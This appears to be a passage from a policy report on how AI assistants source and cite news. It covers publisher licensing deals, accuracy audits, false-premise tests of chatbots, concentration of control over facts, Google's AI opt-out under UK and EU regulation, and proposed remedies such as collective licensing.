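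Deals had mixed results. *Time*, which had contracts with both OpenAI and Perplexity, was among the publishers that the tools identified most accurately. The *San Francisco Chronicle* belongs to Hearst, another OpenAI partner, but ChatGPT recognised only one of its ten excerpts and gave no link. Perplexity's paid version cited copies on other sites for three of ten articles from its partner, the *Texas Tribune*. *Time*'s chief operating officer, Mark Howard, told the testers that the AI companies intended to present partners' work accurately but had not promised to do so every time.

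Each test used ten excerpts per publisher, too few to measure the effect of a deal precisely. But they show that in 2024 and early 2025 a publisher could open its site, sign a contract and still not get reliable credit. They are weak evidence of whether today's assistants get the news right, because the tools tested are now old and naming the source of a quotation is a different task from stating a fact. A year after the second test, GPT-5 answered 85% of the BBC questions correctly but almost never cited the BBC.

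### Local news and local rules

No published study appears to have compared the same assistants' answers about local and national stories from one country. The closest evidence comes from errors in larger audits. Suzgun and colleagues found that failed searches clustered around very local details and the names of little-known people and organisations. In Hindi, failed searches often concerned village incidents, decisions by local administrations, or remarks by people whom English-language media had barely covered.

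In the Canadian audit, models almost never mentioned the Postmedia chain's regional papers in Calgary, Edmonton, Ottawa and Vancouver. That part of the audit used only stories from national outlets, so the regional papers had little chance to appear. It still shows that models asked about Canadian news in general tend to send people to the CBC and a few other national outlets.

A British test found regional errors within a single country. Full Fact, a fact-checking charity, put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the first report on the project, covers the answers to 22 questions on subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Many of the answers were accurate. But when the rules differed between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, several chatbots gave one nation's rules as though they applied throughout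 the UK. Some also presented outdated information as current.

Full Fact doesn't link these mistakes to publishers' blocks, and official websites set out most such rules. But the errors show that an assistant can substitute one place for another, as well as one source for another. More local questions have more pages that nearly match them. If the assistant can't find the local paper's report on the invented swimming pool, for example, it may answer from a report about a pool in another town with a similar name, or from a national article about councils closing pools.

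### Errors that access would not prevent

An assistant can also make mistakes when it has the original report, so missing originals don't explain every error in AI answers about the news. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, a July 2026 audit, tested web browsers whose built-in AI summarises the article on the screen. On average, the article fully supported 82.8% of the sentences in a summary. The figure was about 88% for Microsoft's Edge, 83% for Perplexity's Comet and 77% for Google's Chrome. The remaining sentences, about one in six overall, went at least slightly beyond the article, though they weren't necessarily false.

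Broader audits have found far more problems than the multiple-choice test did. The EBU (2025), an association of public broadcasters, found major accuracy problems in 20% of AI assistants' answers. Including other faults, such as poor sourcing, 45% had at least one significant problem, and these problems appeared across languages and countries. However, the share of answers about BBC content with a significant problem fell from 51% in an earlier BBC study to 37% in the joint report by the EBU and BBC. *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (Bloomberg Government, May 2026) reported on a Forum AI study in which nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections contained at least one factual error.

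These results can be consistent with scores above 90%, because a multiple-choice question tests one fact, while a written answer may contain ten. If each statement has a 4% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, about a third of ten-statement answers will contain at least one error (1 − 0.96¹⁰ = 34%). The EBU's findings are also consistent with the Hindi gap, since long answers can have faults in every language even if one language has more failed searches.

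People who haven't read the original report are more likely to get a name or date wrong in their question, and assistants often accept the mistake, which leads to further errors. Suzgun and colleagues tested four chatbots on 100 questions each about US and Canadian news, with a false detail in every question. A chatbot got credit for rejecting the premise or recovering the true facts.

| Chatbot | Correct on ordinary and altered questions | Noticed the false detail |
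|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 96% → 70% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 96% → 55% | 80% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | Between 88% and 96% → 46% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 88% → 19% | 36% |

In one question, the researchers replaced the civil rights leader Jesse Jackson, who had just died at 84, with his son Jesse Jackson Jr., who was alive, and asked for the dead man's birth name. GPT-5 looked up the wrong man, gave the son's name, cited the son's Wikipedia page and didn't mention that he was still alive. Reports of the father's death were widely available on the web, so the mistake had nothing to do with access to the news. The researchers designed these questions to mislead, so ordinary users will get wrong answers less often than the table shows.

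## Whether control over facts is becoming concentrated

Even if AI answers were always accurate, the companies that run the assistants would still influence which news outlets people hear from. IPPR calls these companies the internet's new gatekeepers. The worry about their epistemic power has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Many people get facts from AI assistants.
2. A few companies run those assistants.
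3. Contracts and publishers' blocks, as well as reliability, determine which sources the assistants use.
4. Users can't see how this happens.
5. Epistemic power is therefore concentrating in a few companies.

The conclusion also assumes that this power used to be more widely spread. Without that assumption, the premises would show only that a few companies hold a lot of it.

### How many people rely on assistants for news

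About 10% of people use AI chatbots for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier, according to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026). Weekly use is higher among the youngest adults (17%) than the oldest (5%), and higher among the heaviest news consumers (18%) than among people who get news once a day (7%). Only 1% of people call chatbots their main source of news, so the typical user has other sources to compare with a chatbot's answer.

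Use is growing mostly in parts of Asia, Africa, Latin America, and Southern and Eastern Europe. It isn't rising in the UK or US, according to Press Gazette's *News publishing trends for 2026*. Several of the regions where use is growing fast have few publishers with licensing deals, so concentrated control over facts may matter more there than in Britain, where IPPR raised the concern.

Far more people see Google's AI Overviews, which appear without the user choosing an assistant. But Google turns them off for some news searches, particularly about breaking stories, and shows a row of articles instead. People searching for this morning's news will mostly get links, though they may get a summary if they search for the background to it. The first premise is therefore stronger for facts in general than for the day's news.

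### Who chooses the sources, and who can tell

IPPR's claim that a handful of companies control the main assistants is hard to dispute, though each company's share of users would be better evidence than a list of names. Microsoft says its grounding service powers nearly every major assistant. If that is roughly right, there may be even fewer independent search systems than assistants.

The third premise is better supported for blocks than for contracts. The BBC and the *New York Times* disappeared from assistants that comply with their blocks, while the effect of contracts on citations is uncertain. The argument can hold even if contracts have little effect, because blocks also remove outlets for reasons unrelated to their accuracy.

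Users can usually see which pages an assistant links to, but not which pages it wasn't allowed to use, and many don't open the links. In the 27 countries and territories where the Reuters Institute asked, 4% of all respondents said they always or often clicked through from a chatbot to the original source, compared with 19% for search. But only 9% used chatbots for news at all, so between a third and a half of those users often click through. They are also more likely than search users to say they click to verify the news or learn about the source.

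A third of people who use chatbots for news also ask them to judge whether a source is reliable, which gives the companies more influence because the same company both chooses the sources and rates them. Among people who use chatbots, 44% trust the news they provide, compared with 17% of people who don't use them. The survey can't show whether using chatbots builds trust or trusting people are more willing to try them.

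### News was concentrated before AI

Search engines and social networks stood between newspapers and their readers before AI chatbots did. The Online Citizen's *Social media overtakes news websites globally as trust falls to record low* (2026) reports that 54% of people use social media and video networks for news, compared with 51% who use news organisations' own sites and apps. Including AI chatbots raises the 54% to only 56%. About four in five people who get news from chatbots therefore also get it from social media, so chatbots have so far mostly added to other intermediaries rather than replaced them.

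Search engines already had some control over which facts people saw, but an AI assistant arguably gives one company more control over the answer to each question. A search engine ranks reports and leaves the reader to choose between them, while an assistant also decides which details to include and how to reconcile reports that disagree.

A standard measure of concentration can help to test this. If each outlet's share of an assistant's news links is *s*, then:

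effective number of outlets = 1 / (*s*₁² + *s*₂² + *s*₃² + …)

The effective number of outlets measures concentration, and ten outlets with 10% of the links each give an effective number of ten. In IPPR's audit, the BBC had 41% of the news links in AI Overviews, which puts the effective number below six regardless of how the other links were distributed. For ChatGPT, where *The Guardian* had 27%, it was below 14. Neither a block nor a contract kept AI Overviews from using the BBC, so a short list of sources isn't by itself a sign that deals are responsible. To show that AI has made news more concentrated, researchers would have to calculate the same number for ordinary search results on the same questions, and IPPR's summary doesn't include that comparison.

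### Different tools and the freedom to switch

Another objection is that the assistants don't all use the same outlets. A British reader who finds no BBC reports in ChatGPT's answers can find plenty in AI Overviews. Blocks and deals may even spread power a little, because they give competing assistants different sources. That helps society more than it helps a person who uses only one assistant and never sees what it leaves out. The differences are also limited, since Carragher and Carley found that five systems ranked outlets in broadly similar ways across many countries.

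Readers can also switch to other sources, which for now is a good objection to the concern about concentration. Hardly anyone depends mainly on chatbots, and a newspaper's website is one click away. But an answer that omits a source seldom gives readers a reason to look for it. Defaults also affect whether people switch. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the British regulator, consulted in September 2026 on a rule about user choice in Google's search services and was still analysing the responses in late October (CMA, *Google's general search services*, 2026). In March, KGI (2026), the institute that Cooper directs, told the CMA that the regulator's proposed rules would do little to give rival search services the data and distribution they need.

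The argument is therefore more convincing as a warning than as a description of 2026. The companies can choose their sources, and outsiders can barely check how they do so, but most people still get news in other ways.

### AI companies and large publishers

An AI company has broad power over which sources its products use, but other organisations' decisions limit that power. OpenAI can change within days which websites ChatGPT favours, as it seems to have done with Reddit in August 2026. But it can't offer BBC reporting if the BBC refuses and OpenAI respects the refusal. If it relies on another company's search index, it also depends on what that company has collected.

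Large publishers have less power over AI companies than their contracts suggest, partly because there are few buyers. Of the 73 public data deals that Jia and colleagues collected, OpenAI was the buyer in 24, Google and Perplexity in another nine, and the buyer was undisclosed in eight. A newspaper that turns OpenAI down has few other places to sell, and OpenAI can often find the same facts elsewhere.

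Large publishers have a much clearer advantage over small ones. Jia and colleagues say that developers negotiate with large holders of content but often scrape smaller ones without paying or overlook them. Google's paid AI pilot fits this pattern. Press Gazette quotes a list of participants that includes *Der Spiegel*, *El País*, *The Guardian* and the *Washington Post*, and PPC Land's *Google tests AI article summaries for select publishers amid traffic concerns* points out that the pilot leaves out smaller outlets with the same or worse traffic problems. A large chain can also close or open hundreds of local papers to AI with one decision, which gives it power over what assistants can say about the towns those papers cover.

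Exclusive contracts would concentrate control over facts further, because each assistant would have access to facts the others couldn't look up. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas found that most data licences are not exclusive. They describe News Corp's deal with OpenAI as an exception, but News Corp has since licensed articles to Meta too, so any exclusivity must have been limited.

### Google and its regulators

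Publishers need Google's search engine to reach readers, which gives Google a power over them that OpenAI lacks. Until regulators changed this in mid-2026, publishers that opted out of AI Overviews also had to give up something in ordinary search.

| Date | What changed |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | The CMA gave Google "strategic market status" in search, which allows the CMA to set rules for its conduct |
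| December 2025 | The European Commission opened an inquiry into Google's AI summaries |
| 3 June 2026 | The CMA ordered Google to let publishers withhold pages from its AI |
| 16 July 2026 | The EU ordered Google to share search data with rivals |
| 31 August 2026 | Google's opt-out from AI search features reached all websites worldwide |
| 3 December 2026 | Google's deadline for complying with most of the CMA's order |
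| 3 March 2027 | Google's deadline for offering the opt-out page by page |

The British order, set out in the CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), covers both training and grounding, in Google Search and in products such as Gemini. Google may not lower a site's ranking in ordinary results for opting out. It must credit publishers clearly and tell them how often their pages appear in AI features and how many clicks they get. Chan (2026), of the Associated Press, reported that the CMA called the opt-out a "world first". *Google promises ‘more focused deals’ with news publishers* (Tobitt, 2026) reported that Google's Sulina Connal had described such a control in February as a "huge engineering project". Less than seven months later, every website had such a control, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Global* (2026).

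Few publishers seem to have used Google's AI opt-out. Chris Dicker of Trusted Reviews said that "everyone is holding off" until Google reveals how many clicks its AI features produce (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Publishers wait for click data before testing Google’s AI opt-out*). Google had told publishers how often their pages appeared, but not how often people clicked on them. It had to give British publishers the click data by 3 December. A month before that deadline, it had nothing to announce (Southern, 2026, *Google Says No AI Click Reporting News Yet, Ahead Of UK Deadline*), and nobody appears to have reported yet on what it delivered.

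The best public estimate of the traffic lost by opting out comes from a single website that opted out to see what would happen. Southern (2026), in *Google's AI Features Sent One Site An Estimated 21% Of Its Clicks*, reported that the site estimated AI features had supplied 21% of its clicks from Google. The site may also have gained some clicks on its ordinary listings after opting out, which would make its net loss lower than 21%. We can't tell from one site what a newspaper would lose, but the figure explains why publishers hesitate to opt out.

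A newspaper that opts out alone also gains little. If ten papers report the same story and one opts out, Google can write its summary from the other nine. That summary still appears above the link to the paper that opted out, and IPPR says people are only about half as likely to click on news links when a summary is present. If all ten opted out, Google would have to use weaker sources or show no summary. Each paper therefore does best if its rivals opt out and it doesn't, so few will probably opt out first.

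Google may be adding to the pressure. It has reportedly threatened to drop publishers from its paid pilot if they opt out of AI Overviews (Tobitt, 2026, *'Travesty' if publishers don't take up chance to opt out*). Digiday's *Google’s AI opt-out leaves publishers with a choice they can’t safely use* notes that Google also includes every site by default. David Buttle, founder of a publishers' coalition on AI standards, thinks Google wants to send just enough traffic that publishers stay without asking for money.

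Publishers asked the CMA for separate switches for AI Overviews and AI Mode, because a newspaper might need to appear in AI Overviews, which are prominent, but not in AI Mode. They also wanted to be able to allow grounding while refusing training. The CMA declined, partly because more switches would make the choice harder to understand. Google had argued that publishers who allowed grounding but refused training would be "free-riding" on AI products that training makes possible. That argument is weak if news adds as little to a model's general knowledge as the Swiss experiments suggest, because Google would lose little when publishers refused training.

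The order bars Google from paying another company to crawl a site that has opted out, but it still lets Google use open datasets. If Common Crawl copies the newspaper's report on the swimming pool, Google can train on that copy. The CMA reasoned that these datasets don't give Google a special advantage because they are available to everyone. That makes sense as competition policy, but it leaves the newspaper with less control than the order seems to provide.

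The European Commission is still deciding what to do. Its competition chief, Teresa Ribera, said the inquiry would examine whether Google had treated publishers unfairly and put rival AI developers "at a disadvantage", DW reported. In July the Commission asked publishers whether they planned to use Google's AI opt-out and what would persuade them to, according to *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google’s AI opt-out is any use* (Stanciuc, 2026).

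### Whether data costs favour rich developers

Licences are cheap for the largest AI companies but too expensive for most others. OpenAI pays News Corp about $50 million a year, less than 1.5% of its reported 2024 revenue of at least $3.5 billion. Almost no university laboratory could afford that.

Oderinwale and Kazlauskas call open collections such as Common Crawl a competitive floor for the data market. Deleting newspapers' articles from Common Crawl would therefore make licences more valuable and put developers who can't afford one at a disadvantage.

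The harm to open developers' training seems modest so far, judging by the smaller Apertus model, though the larger model's weaker results leave some doubt. Computing power is probably a bigger obstacle, since even a university with licenses to every newspaper in Europe would need thousands of processors to train a leading model.

Open models also lack live news, such as this morning's council vote, unless somebody connects them to a search index, which few organisations can build. Even rich companies are at a disadvantage to Google. Until the opt-out, Google could build AI Overviews from pages it had collected for search, while OpenAI had to respect a block or buy a licence. The CMA expects its order to narrow this gap, since publishers can now refuse both companies. Google objected that the order could "place Google under heavier restrictions than its close AI rivals". That is legally true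 in Britain, although OpenAI already appears to obey most blocks.

The EU's July order (Euronews, *EU orders Google to open Android to rival AI services*, 2026) deals with the search problem more directly. It lets rival search engines and AI chatbots get daily records of searches, with locations down to small regions, for five years at prices based on cost (Rijo, *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries*, 2026). The records don't include newspaper articles, but they could help a rival learn which page people want when they search for the pool in a particular town. In the Hindi tests, weak search caused more errors than blocking did, but the order doesn't cover India.

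### Whether payment sustains reporting

Publishers reply that lost traffic will leave fewer reporters to find new facts, whoever controls them. Google searches sent 33% fewer visits to more than 2,500 news sites in November 2025 than a year earlier, according to Chartbeat figures in The Nation Thailand's *Social media overtakes news websites as AI reshapes global media*, though AI may not be the only cause. Publishers expect search traffic to fall by another 43% over three years, according to IPPR. Any loss of reporting would affect every assistant, including those whose makers paid for licences.

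This argument is sound about the cost of reporting, but it is less certain that licences are the solution. A payment supports new facts only if the publisher spends it on reporting. Nobody appears to have tested whether this happens by comparing the number of reporters at licensed and unlicensed newspapers over time. Most of the known money also goes to large publishers, whose stories other outlets are most likely to repeat. A dollar would probably add more to factual coverage if it went to the only newspaper at a council meeting than if it funded the tenth report on an election.

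The method of payment matters for the same reason. If ChatGPT paid British publishers according to their share of links in IPPR's audit, *The Guardian* would get 27% of the money, and a weekly paper cited once a year would get almost nothing. Jia and colleagues propose an open market that would pay for data according to its usefulness. A developer would train small models on samples of a dataset, measure the improvement, and estimate what the full dataset would be worth to a large model. This could help small sellers whom buyers now overlook. But the Swiss tests showed that small models are bad at learning obscure facts, so the method could value a local newspaper at almost nothing even when it contains facts that a larger model lacks.

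Payment rules can also protect established AI companies. A fixed fee of $20 million a year would be a minor expense for Google but would shut out most new developers. A fee of 1% of revenue would be $35 million for a company with $3.5 billion in revenue and nothing for a university model with no revenue. Owen Meredith, then head of the News Media Association, argued that making the market leader pay would stop big companies "from monopolising AI". That is plausible if the rule applies to Google because of its position in search, but much less plausible if every developer has to pay the same amount.

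### What the remedies would do to coverage

The main proposals differ in how much they would change the facts an assistant can state. The table compares their likely effects on the invented vote about the swimming pool, which only one small paper reported, and on a national story that the BBC and ten other outlets covered.

| Remedy | The swimming pool vote | The national story |
|---|---|---|
| Collective licensing | Assistants could use the report if the paper joins and their search finds it | Little change in the facts, more publishers paid |
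| Source labels | Same answer, but readers could tell where it came from | The same |
| A BBC-led public news service | Helps only if the service covers the town | ChatGPT and Gemini could gain the BBC's account |
| Opt-out from Google's AI search | AI Overviews would lose the vote if the paper leaves, but its ordinary link would remain | Other outlets would fill the gap |
| UK bill on undeclared crawlers | Fewer AI companies could copy the report without permission | Little change |
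| EU order on search data | Rivals might find the report more easily in EU countries | Little change |

Collective licensing has the most potential to get local facts into AI models, because a newspaper with three staff can join a scheme more easily than it can negotiate with OpenAI. IPPR wants the British government to help set up such agreements and require fair payment. Todd Davies and Spencer Cohen told the CMA that an opt-out wouldn't be enough and that Britain needs mandatory licensing. They pointed to the EU, where publishers gained a legal right to refuse or charge for the use of their content but lacked the bargaining power to benefit much from it. A mandatory scheme would avoid that problem, but it would also take away publishers' right to refuse unless the law let them stay out.

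IPPR also proposes standard "nutrition labels" that show where AI answers come from. These labels can't supply missing facts, and they would help only readers who look at them. They would be more useful if they listed outlets the assistant couldn't use, such as the BBC or the local paper, than if they listed the outlets behind an answer, which links already show. Readers would then have a reason to look elsewhere. The CMA's order requires some transparency about sources, since Google has to explain how it selects the publishers it credits and how it monitors the accuracy of those credits.

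IPPR's third proposal is public funding for a BBC-led AI news service. This could bring the BBC back into ChatGPT's answers, the absence that most troubled IPPR, and public money can pay for reporting that no AI company would buy. But the service would also make the BBC, already the top source in AI Overviews, more dominant. If it were free to AI companies, they would have less reason to pay other publishers. Including local papers in the service, and paying them for it, would reduce both risks and add more facts than the BBC could alone.

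The separate opt-out from Google is the only one of these remedies already available everywhere, and at first it can only remove sources from AI Overviews. The loss is milder than on ChatGPT because Google still lists the newspaper's own page below the summary. The page-by-page version due in March 2027 could reduce the loss further. A newspaper could withhold an expensive investigation, which gives it something to sell, and keep its council reports available for AI Overviews. Coverage would benefit later, and only if Google then pays for reporting that wouldn't otherwise exist. The CMA has promised to bring forward work on fair terms "if needed".

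The UK's Automated Online Software (Access and Transparency) Bill would require any bot that visits a British website to declare who runs it, how to contact them and how the content will be used. The heads of eight national newspapers asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support the bill, in a letter calling trusted information critical to "our epistemic security" (Tobitt, 2026, *Guardian and Sun agree on ban for deceptive AI bots*). Damian Hinds, a Conservative MP, introduced it without government backing. Its second reading was due on 16 October. Such bills seldom pass, though Tobitt (2026), in *UK news industry backs law to stop deceptive AI scraping*, thinks it could influence other legislation. New York's legislature has passed a similar measure for news sites, which in June was awaiting the governor's signature.

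A law like this would make refusals more effective, so it could reduce coverage at first. Grok, for example, might lose its unusually good access to the BBC if British publishers could identify and block its crawler. But the duty to state a purpose could help other developers. Many sites now ban every crawler they don't recognise, including those of universities and archives. If false declarations were illegal, a newspaper could block commercial AI crawlers and still admit a historian's, with some confidence that its declaration was true.
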